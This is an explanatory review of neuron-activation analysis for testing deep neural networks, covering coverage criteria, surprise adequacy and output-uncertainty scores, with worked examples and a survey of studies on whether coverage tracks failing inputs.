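# Why neuron activations are a weak guide to failing test inputs and to retraining deep neural networks

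## What neuron-activation analysis measures and what it was meant to do

Neuron-activation analysis is a way of testing deep neural networks, the layered programs behind image recognition, speech recognition and today's language models. A tester feeds the network an input, records the numbers its internal units produce, and turns them into a score. Since 2017, software engineers have proposed dozens of such scores. They hoped to use them to identify, before anyone checked the network's answers, which inputs it gets wrong and which are worth adding to its training data.

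The idea came from ordinary software testing, where engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. How well it carries over to neural networks is disputed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on the largest branch of the field and linked a dip in publications in 2021 to growing scepticism about coverage scores. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried several of these scores on language models and concluded that they help judge how varied a set of tests is, but remain "largely a placebo" for exposing errors caused by deliberately altered inputs.

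### Neurons, activations and output probabilities

A deep neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation. It takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, write this as

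$$N(X) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \, N_i(X) + b\Big)$$

where $N_i(X)$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the previous layer, $w_i$ its weight, $b$ the bias and $\sigma$ the activation function. One common choice of $\sigma$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. A neuron that receives 0.5 and 1.0, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.3, therefore outputs 0.3. Change the second weight to −2 and the sum is −0.7, so the output is 0.

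A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. An input's activation trace is the list of activations of a chosen set of neurons, usually those in one layer.

A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's outputs closely match the labels. When the network later makes a mistake, testers have a large table of weights to inspect instead of a faulty line of code, so they looked for something else to measure.

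A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer has one number per class, and a function called softmax rescales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Testers read the results as probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. A regression network outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, and usually doesn't produce such probabilities. A failing input is one for which a classifier predicts the wrong class or a regression network's prediction is off by more than a set tolerance.

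### Why testers want to guess before they label

Someone has to know the right answer for an input to tell whether a network fails on it. Inputs are cheap to collect, since a car with a camera produces them all day, but labeling them with the right answers costs money. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs in more than 20,000 categories, took more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years to label.

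Some labels cost far more than others. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, worked with Hyundai on networks that divide road scenes into regions such as lanes, vehicles and road markings. To train these networks, a person must colour in each region of every training image. Hyundai's costs are confidential, so the paper estimates them from a publicly listed price of 87 US cents per segment per worker. With five to ten segments per image, three workers per image for reliability and 24 frames per second, labelling one second of driving video costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

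At those prices, teams label only some of their inputs, and their choice affects how many failures they find. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 unlabelled images are failing inputs. Five hundred images chosen at random will contain about ten of them, whereas a perfect ranking would put all 200 first. Random selection of the same number of inputs is the baseline that any test selection method should beat, and it takes almost no computation.

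### The analogy with code coverage

Testers of conventional software face a similar problem and partly solve it with coverage criteria. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the two sides of every "if", that they execute. A test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs, so low coverage is a warning, and some industries set minimum levels. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, cite a European space standard that requires 100 per cent statement coverage at its two most critical levels.

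Code coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because the code that runs the network is a short series of matrix operations and every input passes through all of it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly picked inputs through each of 15 networks and reached 100 per cent code coverage every time. The activations did vary from input to input, so they proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code.

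Pei and colleagues argue that a neuron in a network is like a statement in a program, because each transforms the output of an earlier one and passes on the result. A neuron with a low output has little influence on later neurons, and one that outputs zero has none, so it resembles a statement that did not run. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger things such as noses or wheels, though Pei and colleagues concede that a neuron cannot always be tied to an object. Their example is a network that distinguishes faces from cars and would misclassify a clown's face as a car because the nose is red. Random test photographs will almost never activate the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron together, so the mistake stays hidden. On the ten random inputs, the share of neurons with an activation above 0.75 never exceeded 34 per cent, and on the ImageNet classifiers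 it was at most 1.5 per cent.

The analogy is imperfect because a statement either runs or does not, while a neuron computes a value for every input. As Usman and colleagues point out, nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and only the values differ. Any definition of neuron coverage therefore has to specify which values count.

### What DeepXplore claimed

DeepXplore is a program that generates test inputs. It needs several networks trained for the same task and a starting input on which they all agree. It then alters the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases

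$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the class $c$ that all the networks first predicted, $F_j$ is the network chosen to predict a different class, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The first two terms push the networks' predictions apart. The third, weighted by $\lambda_2$, raises neuron coverage. Once two networks give the same input different classes, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the input.

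The program found thousands of such disagreements in networks for image recognition, driving and malware detection, and took about a second on a laptop to find one. In the best-known case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

Pei and colleagues made three claims for neuron coverage itself. One was that it tracks how many of a network's learned rules a test suite (a set of inputs used together) has exercised. Their evidence came from a small classifier with 268 neurons, run on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each digit activated about 84 of the neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared only 45.9. So activations depend on what is in the picture, but the experiment did not test whether they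 also depend on the network classifying it correctly.

Another claim was that neuron coverage makes the generated inputs more diverse. With the coverage term switched on, the generated digits lay further from their starting images in all three runs of the experiment (in the first, an average pixel distance of 283.3 against 237.9), but the number of disagreements fell, from 871 to 776 in that run. The paper defends this trade-off on the grounds that many failing inputs can come from one fault (a single underlying cause), so a large number of near-identical failures is little guide to how many faults there are. It also concedes that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors.

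The last claim was that the generated images could help repair a network. Adding 100 of them to the 60,000 training digits and training for five more rounds raised accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images did. (An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make the network err.) The generated images had all passed the disagreement test as well as serving the coverage goal, so the gain cannot be credited to coverage alone.

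### The standard coverage criteria

Ren and colleagues give a definition that covers most later criteria. A criterion divides the network into units, each a neuron or a group of neurons, and uses a rule to assign each unit a value based on its activations over the whole test suite. It then adds up the values and usually divides by the number of units. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists more than forty criteria for the simplest kind of network, which differ in their units and rules, and a handful of them recur in nearly every experiment.

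Neuron coverage (NC) is the simplest. For a test suite $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where the surrounding text clearly means "at least one".) Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold $t$. Usman and colleagues measured it at several thresholds, using the same 20-layer classifier and the same standard test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Coverage was 100 per cent at thresholds of 0 and 0.2, 99.16 per cent at 0.5, and 13.99 per cent at 0.75.

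*DeepGauge* replaced the single threshold with a range for each neuron $n$. Ma and colleagues recorded the neuron's lowest and highest activations over the training set, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. They called the interval between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and they expected defects in both.

K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts the major function region of every neuron into $k$ equal sections and counts how many of them the test suite reaches:

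$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\text{number of sections that some } x \in T \text{ reaches}}{k \times |N|}$$

In their experiments $k$ was 1,000 or 10,000, so a single neuron could contribute thousands of targets.

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) looks outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test drives above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test drives below $\text{low}_n$. Then

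$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

The second formula, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only neurons whose activation exceeds the upper bound, on the theory that unusually active neurons carry the most information.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) ignores absolute values and compares neurons within a layer. It is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test:

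$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \text{top}_k(x,i)\big|}{|N|}$$

where $\text{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$ for input $x$.

Ma and colleagues claimed that higher coverage on these criteria potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting a network's defects. To support this, they added adversarial examples to ordinary test suites and showed that coverage rose. On a digit classifier with 148 neurons, one attack raised KMNC (with 10,000 sections) from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent, NBC from 9.1 to 16.2 and SNAC from 13.5 to 27.7, but top-1 coverage only from 62.2 to 66.2. However, the added examples also doubled the suites from 10,000 to 20,000 images. Some of the rise may come from the larger size, and some from how unusual the added images are, whether or not the network fails on them.

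A coverage criterion in the traditional sense must also meet formal conditions. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, name three: adding a test must never lower the score, the order of the tests must not change it, and it must have a known maximum, so that a tester can tell when to stop. Criteria that count how many discrete targets the tests cover, including all of those above, meet these conditions automatically. The paper criticizes NLC, a 2023 criterion that uses the continuous activations of a whole layer, on these grounds.

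### An example with four neurons

Take a network with a single inner layer of four neurons and a threshold of 0.5, and three test inputs.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Above 0.5 | NC of the suite so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 and 4 | 50% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 and 4 | 50% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 75% |

Input A activates two of the four neurons, giving 50 per cent coverage. Input B activates the same two and adds nothing. Input C activates only neuron 2, which is 25 per cent coverage by itself, but it raises the total to 75 per cent. Neuron 3 remains uncovered. A tester who selected inputs by neuron coverage would keep A and C and drop B.

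Other criteria differ on whether B adds coverage. Under top-1 coverage it does, because its most active neuron is number 4 while A's is number 1. Coverage rises from 25 to 50 to 75 per cent as the three inputs are added. Under KMNC, with two sections per neuron and a training range of 0 to 1, A reaches four of the eight sections, B reaches the same four, and C brings the total to seven, or 87.5 per cent. NBC stays at zero because no activation falls outside the training range.

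These calculations don't use the correct labels, so every figure in the table would be the same if the network misclassified B and got A and C right. Coverage can point to failing inputs only if those inputs tend to activate neurons in ways that the rest of the suite does not, which is an empirical question.

### Surprise adequacy

Under KMNC, A, B and C each score exactly 50 per cent when taken alone, because one input puts each neuron into one section. Almost any single input therefore scores $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of sections, and under top-k coverage all single inputs get the same score. Feng and colleagues raise this as an objection to ranking inputs by such criteria. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) had argued more broadly, in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, that counting neurons may describe a set of inputs but conveys little about any one of them,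 and that it discards how far an activation went beyond the familiar range.

Their alternative, surprise adequacy, scores each input individually by how far its activation trace lies from those of the training data, on the reasoning that networks are more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs. It has three common versions.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell-shaped bump on every training trace and adds the bumps up:

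$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i} K\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(x)$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the activation trace of $x$, $A$ is the set of training traces and $K$ is the bump. Low density means high surprise. For classifiers Kim, Feldt and Yoo compare an input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, since an image can look ordinary in general and still be a strange example of a "7".

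Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses the borders between classes. Find the training trace closest to the new input among those that share its predicted class; call that training input $x_a$ and the distance $\text{dist}_a$. Then, starting from $x_a$ and not from the new input, find the closest training trace of any other class, at distance $\text{dist}_b$. The score is

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}$$

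In the four-neuron example, suppose A and C are the only training inputs and belong to different classes, and B is a new input that the network puts in A's class. The distance from B to A is about 0.26 and from A to C about 1.07, so B's surprise is about 0.25, which is low. If B were as far from A as C is, its surprise would be 1. DSA needs classes, so it does not apply to regression.

Both versions have to search through the training traces for every new input, which becomes slow when there are very many. The Hyundai study therefore introduced a third version, Mahalanobis-distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA). It boils the training traces of a class down to their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $S$, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together:

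$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha(x)-\mu)^{T} S^{-1} (\alpha(x)-\mu)}$$

With a single neuron, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the training activations average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an activation of 0.8 scores 3. With many neurons, a deviation counts more in directions where the training data vary little.

Surprise coverage turns surprise into a coverage criterion. It divides the range from zero to a chosen upper limit into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. The upper limit matters because surprise has no natural maximum and extremely surprising inputs may be worthless as tests. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would get a high surprise score from an animal classifier without testing it usefully. Kim, Feldt and Yoo therefore wanted inputs that were surprising but not excessively so, whereas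 most later experiments take the most surprising inputs first.

### Output uncertainty

The remaining family of scores uses only the softmax probabilities at the network's output, not the inner layers. These scores are high when no class is clearly the most probable.

DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

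DeepGini is the chance that two classes drawn independently at random, according to the network's probabilities, will differ. For the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it is 1 − 0.9606, or about 0.04. For (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), it is 1 − 0.345, or about 0.66, close to the three-class maximum of two thirds.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compare DeepGini with even simpler measures. The simplest is 1 minus the highest probability, which gives 0.02 and 0.60 for the same two inputs. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is the standard measure of spread in information theory and gives about 0.11 and 1.08 with natural logarithms. Feng and colleagues call entropy almost equivalent to their score but prefer theirs because it is easier to compute.

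With two classes, the three measures always rank inputs in the same order, but with more classes their rankings can differ. For example, suppose a model gives one input the class probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0) and another (0.55, 0.225, 0.225). One minus the top probability is higher for the first input, at 0.50 against 0.45, while DeepGini is higher for the second, at 0.60 against 0.50, because the uncertainty there extends to a third class.

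Studies often compare these scores in a single table, although the scores have little in common. Coverage and surprise are computed from the inner layers, and output uncertainty from the last layer alone. Only coverage describes a set of inputs; the other two describe a single input.

| Score | Computed from | Applies to | Needs the training data | Works for regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, TKNC | inner activations | a test suite | no | yes |
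| KMNC, NBC, SNAC | inner activations | a test suite | yes, for each neuron's range | yes |
| LSA, MDSA | activation trace, usually of one inner layer | a single input | yes | yes |
| DSA | activation trace, usually of one inner layer | a single input | yes | no |
| DeepGini, 1 minus top probability, entropy | output probabilities | a single input | no | no |

### Three uses to judge separately

The oldest use of neuron-activation analysis is scoring test suites. Coverage criteria were made to help a team judge whether its tests are thorough enough to trust, or which of two suites is better. Guo and colleagues state the underlying assumption that suites with greater coverage are more likely to uncover errors. For this to hold, suites with higher coverage must expose more failures than other suites of the same size, and not merely because they contain more unusual inputs.

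To find failing inputs, a team starts with a pile of unlabelled inputs, can label only some of them, and wants to label the likely failures first. This requires a score for each input. Surprise and output uncertainty provide one directly, but coverage has to be adapted, for instance by always picking next the input that covers the most neurons not yet covered. In the Hyundai study, Kim and colleagues suggested that if surprise tracks errors closely enough, a team can skip labelling the unsurprising inputs altogether. They reported cost savings of up to 50 per cent with negligible loss of accuracy in the evaluation. Experiments on finding failing inputs mostly report APFD, a ranking measure that is higher the earlier the failing inputs appear.

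The third use is choosing data for retraining, which succeeds if the retrained network performs better. In early work, Kim, Feldt and Yoo reported that picking additional training inputs across a broad range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5 per cent. Weiss and Tonella warn that choosing retraining data is a different goal from finding failing inputs. They argue that retraining mainly needs inputs that were underrepresented in the training set, and an input can fail for other reasons. For example, a digit too blurred for anyone to read is a failing input if the network misclassifies it, but the network may learn almost nothing from its label.

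## Correlation between coverage and failures in generated test suites

If suites with greater coverage expose more failures, coverage and failures should rise together across many suites built for one network. Several groups have tested this, or something close to it, since 2019. Most found no dependable relation, and one found a relation under particular conditions. Guo and colleagues still list whether structural coverage correlates with failures among the field's open challenges.

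These studies report correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. A coefficient near 1 means that suites with more coverage nearly always have more failures, one near −1 means that they nearly always have fewer, and one near 0 means that coverage does not predict the number of failures. A positive correlation is usually called strong above 0.7 and weak below 0.3 or 0.4.

### Keeping suite size fixed

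Larger test suites have higher coverage and contain more failures. Adding a test never lowers NC, and if a network fails on 5 per cent of its inputs, random suites of 100 inputs will contain about five failures and random suites of 1,000 about fifty. Across a mixture of the two sizes, coverage and failures will therefore rise together, even if coverage doesn't help a tester choose between two suites of the same size. That is the choice a tester faces, because labelling costs depend on the number of inputs.

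Early evidence for coverage did not control for suite size. Ma and colleagues, for example, doubled their suites with adversarial examples. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) repeated that kind of comparison with a control. A suite of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a 20-layer network a k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) of 58.53 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83 per cent, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50. The group's rewritten version of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020, revised 2023), reports the same pattern for a digit classifier, whose KMNC rose from 61.53 per cent to 65.87 with adversarial images and to 68.77 with ordinary ones. A rise in KMNC after a suite is doubled is therefore not evidence that the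 criterion responds to failures.

Code coverage, which inspired neuron coverage, has the same problem in ordinary software testing. According to Yan and colleagues, Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and test effectiveness in Java programs when they held suite size constant.

### One suite and 100 networks

One way to keep suite size constant is to use a single suite and vary the network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on each of the three sets of adversarial examples. This gave them 100 networks, and the whole experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

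The researchers measured the coverage of the standard test images on every network, along with two estimates of robustness (resistance to small deliberate alterations). The CLEVER score estimates the size of the smallest alteration that could change the network's answer, so a higher score indicates more robustness. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a lower value indicates more robustness.

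Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Kendall's coefficient, used here, is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is the less robust one in about 65% of pairs. No other criterion correlated significantly with robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the only positive correlation was a weak one between SNAC and the CLEVER score, while KMNC, TKNC and likelihood-based surprise had negative correlations.

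This is indirect evidence about failures. A network with many idle neurons gets low coverage from any suite, so differences in coverage between networks partly reflect their size and design, and Dong and colleagues found that some correlations changed between families of architectures. Robustness also differs from the number of failures that a suite exposes. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating high coverage as proof that a network will withstand attack.

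### Forcing coverage up during an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the suites instead. They used eight networks, ranging in size from 478 neurons to more than 560,000. Four read MNIST digits, two classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two predict steering angles from road images. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each and measured NC at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

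Every suite began as a random selection of test images with equal numbers from each class, which an adversarial attack then altered. The team used two attacks. Carlini–Wagner looks for a small alteration that changes the network's answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) sets a limit on how far any pixel may move and maximises the network's error within that limit. Neither attack changes NC much by itself, so the team added a term that rewards a more even spread of activations. With this term, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the alteration $\delta$ that minimises

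$$\alpha \, L\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;+\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{div}\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

Here $h(x+\delta)$ is the network's output for the altered image and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$, weighted by $\alpha$, falls as the output moves away from $y$. The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

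The last part, which is new, treats the activations of a layer $l$ as shares of a total and measures their Kullback–Leibler divergence from $U$, the uniform distribution, in which every neuron has the same share. The divergence is zero when the shares are equal and grows as a few neurons dominate. For a layer with activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is about 0.27. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evenness counts, and the team tried values from 0 to 100,000.

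The term pulls the activations of all the neurons in a layer towards their average, so it doesn't always increase coverage. It lifts low activations over a low threshold but can also pull high ones below a high threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, NC rose by an average of 17 per cent of its original value, and in one case it nearly doubled. At 0.75, it fell by an average of 16 per cent on one of the driving networks. The correlations use the coverage that each suite reached, so they don't depend on the term always increasing coverage.

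Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds make 64 coefficients for each outcome. (For naturalness, there were only four networks but two measures.)

| Outcome compared with NC | Strong positive | Weaker positive | Negative | No coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failing inputs | 2 | 21 | 33 | 8 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 19 | 44 | 0 |
| Evenness of predicted classes | 3 | 36 | 21 | 4 |

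#### Failing inputs

Harel-Canada and colleagues counted an altered image as a defect if the network got it wrong. For the driving networks, they first divided the range of steering angles into 25 intervals of two degrees and treated each as a class.

Both strong positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, come from one ten-layer digit network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the coefficient for the same network and attack is −0.67. Under PGD, all four of the network's coefficients lie between −0.18 and 0.14. A five-layer network of the same type has coefficients of −0.23 and −0.18 under Carlini–Wagner at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. The most consistent support for NC comes from a 56-layer CIFAR-10 network, where five of the eight coefficients lie between 0.52 and 0.59. A tester with a new network could not know which of these patterns to expect.

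The weight $\lambda$ provides a second line of evidence, closer to a controlled experiment because the team set it directly. The attacks succeeded on an average of 65 per cent of images with $\lambda$ at 0, 53 per cent at 1, 48 per cent at 100 and 35 per cent at 100,000. This drop is to be expected when an optimiser has two objectives, since any change to the image that evens out the activations leaves less freedom to cause a mistake. The result is a good reason not to make NC the goal of a program that generates failing inputs, but it is weaker evidence that, among images already collected, those with high coverage fail less often. Each correlation coefficient also pools suites from attacks that differ in strength and target layer, and these settings may themselves affect both coverage and failures.

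#### What happens to the images

The team judged naturalness with two measures from research on image generators, both of which rely on a separate recognition network. The Inception Score is high when that network assigns each image clearly to one class and the set includes many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and a low value means the two sets look alike. Neither measure suits handwritten digits, so the team used them only for the CIFAR-10 and driving networks.

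Higher coverage mostly went with less natural images. For example, a suite with an NC of 0.29 had an FID of 0.10, while one with an NC of 0.33 had an FID of 2.96 and much heavier visible noise. The paper states that raising NC invariably raises FID. This is a little too strong, since eight of its 32 coefficients for FID are slightly negative, but the average across networks is positive for both attacks at every threshold. More than half of the PGD results were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute this to the attack's limit on pixel changes, which leaves little variation to measure.

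A suite full of noise can contain many failing inputs and still be of little use, because the network may never receive such images in practice. The team found an extreme case in suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, a later program that distorts road images to test driving networks. Many of the generated driving scenes had turned completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles. Across both programs, only one correlation, for DeepTest, was strong enough to support NC on any of the three outcomes.

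#### Predicted classes

The last outcome is how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the classes. If $p_c$ is the share of a suite's images that the network puts in class $c$, and there are $|C|$ classes, then

$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log p_c}{\log |C|}$$

This measure is 1 when the network predicts every class equally often and 0 when it always predicts the same one. The coefficients don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions. Only 21 are negative and 39 are positive, most of them weak, and the average across networks is slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold.

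A follow-up experiment on digits gives better evidence that raising coverage can skew a network's predictions. Some digits activate more neurons than others at almost any threshold, with 8 near the top and 6 at the bottom. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them using an attack with its coverage term switched on. Neuron coverage (NC) rose by about 40 per cent, and the share of images the network classified as 8 rose from 10 to 45 per cent. The attack raised coverage by pushing images of other digits towards 8, which activates more neurons than most digits. The experiment used one network and one set of 300 images, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

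Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and state that they do not claim neuron coverage is useless. They warn against using it as the objective for generating tests, and recommend searching for failures, realistic images and varied predictions together.

### Credit for the search

Programs such as DeepXplore find many failing inputs, but Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that coverage contributes little to this. In a short exploratory study on two datasets, they found adversarial examples nearly everywhere in the finely divided activation space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were sparse there. They concluded that the failures in high-coverage suites more likely come from the adversarial search that accompanies the coverage goal than from the goal itself.

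Under KMNC, for example, an attacker may be able to find a failing input in almost any region of the space that the metric's sections mark out. If so, a suite can consist entirely of failing inputs and still cover very little of that space, while another suite covers much of it without containing any. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term switched on, which fits this reading. The study's exploratory scale limits what it can establish alone, but its results agree with the falling success rates in later work by Harel-Canada and colleagues.

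### Suites with a chosen share of failures

The main dissent comes from the group that showed the effect of suite size, in its revision of a 2020 paper. The 2020 version concluded that the link between coverage and failures does not hold in general for structural coverage, meaning criteria that count neurons or sections of their activation ranges. The revision calls its conclusions "relatively positive", largely because it adds a new kind of suite. Its structural results over all classes are just as poor as those in the original.

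Yan and colleagues built 500 test suites of 800 inputs each for each of ten pairings of network and dataset, which covered images, steering, speech and newsgroup posts. They randomly chose the share of failing inputs in each suite, from 0 to 70 per cent, and filled the rest with inputs that the network got right. Every suite for a classifier contained every class. Well-trained networks fail on too few ordinary inputs to supply so many failures, so the researchers added adversarial examples.

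In these suites, structural coverage mostly did not rise with the share of failing inputs. Top-k coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in 10 per cent of the 30 combinations of network and attack, and a negative one in 27 per cent. KMNC was negatively correlated with failures on most image classifiers. Its coefficient for the digit network under Carlini–Wagner was −0.94, so suites with more failures tended to cover fewer sections. According to the group, failing inputs tend to drive neurons towards the ends of their ranges, so many of these inputs cover the same few sections.

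Results for boundary coverage (NBC) depended heavily on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, its correlation with failures was 0.80 when the adversarial images came from the fast gradient sign method, which makes one large step, and −0.34 when they came from Carlini–Wagner, which keeps alterations small. Both kinds of image fool the network, so NBC appears to respond to the amount of distortion rather than to the mistake. Correlations were higher overall on the driving networks but varied just as much. On one of them, the correlation for NC was 0.65 when the failing images had patches blocked out and −0.76 when they had altered lighting.

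#### When structural coverage does track failures

Yan and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the six image classifiers with suites drawn from only a tenth of the classes, so each suite for a ten-class dataset such as MNIST contained images of a single class. On the digit network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the coefficient rose from −0.05 to 0.72 for NC, from 0.11 to 0.80 for top-k coverage, and from −0.94 to 0.79 for KMNC. The coefficient for NC was positive in all 24 combinations of classifier and attack. Other criteria had exceptions, including a CIFAR-10 network on which the coefficient for KMNC stayed negative under every attack.

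Misclassified inputs explain this, because different classes activate different neurons. In a suite made only of sevens, a seven that the network mistakes for a one activates neurons that correctly classified sevens do not, so coverage rises. If the suite already contains ones, those neurons are already active and the mistake adds no coverage. The correlation between coverage and failures weakened steadily as the group added classes. In a separate test, the group kept the share of failures at one half and varied only the number of classes. NC rose with the number of classes, with correlation coefficients between 0.65 and 1.00.

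The positive result holds only when suites are equal in size, failing inputs are largely adversarial, and images come from very few classes. The last condition limits its value for finding failures in a finished suite. If a tester knows that every image shows a seven, any other prediction is a failure, whatever the coverage. The group instead proposes generating new tests from one class at a time. In a small trial on the digit network, it altered 200 starting images using NC as a guide, and got more failing inputs when those images came from fewer classes. The trial raised the activation of idle neurons without a separate term for causing errors, so it is some evidence against the argument that adversarial search alone accounts for the failures. However, it covers only one network, and testers who start from mixed classes would lose the benefit.

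#### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage, which Yan and colleagues call non-structural, correlated better with failures on suites that contained all the classes. The likelihood-based version had at least a moderate correlation with the share of failing inputs in most cases, and the correlation was 0.97 on the digit network under all four attacks. The distance-based version had similar correlations on most networks, but negative ones on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ranging from −0.26 to −0.60. Neither version changed consistently with the number of classes. Yan and colleagues call structural and non-structural coverage complementary because most structural criteria rise with the variety of the tests, while surprise coverage rises with failures. They suggest generating tests class by class with structural coverage first, then switching to surprise coverage once the tests are varied enough.

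The high coefficients depend, however, on the upper limit of surprise coverage, which is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs. The group set the limit at the highest surprise value of any test input, which excludes nothing. When it lowered the limit to leave out the top 2 to 10 per cent, the correlation fell at every step. In the 2020 version, when Chen and colleagues cut off the top tenth, the likelihood-based coefficient for a CIFAR-10 network under Carlini–Wagner fell from 0.68 to −0.86. A tester who uses the limit as its inventors intended could therefore get the opposite of the main result, and according to both versions of the study, no guidance exists on where to set it.

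The correlation also depends on the choice of networks and on how the test suites are composed, which makes it hard to rely on. The 2020 version included two ImageNet classifiers, on which the likelihood-based coefficients were close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.19. The revision has no ImageNet network. On CIFAR-100, with the same type of network and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the coefficient was −0.16 in the 2020 version and 0.51 in the revision, which composed its suites differently.

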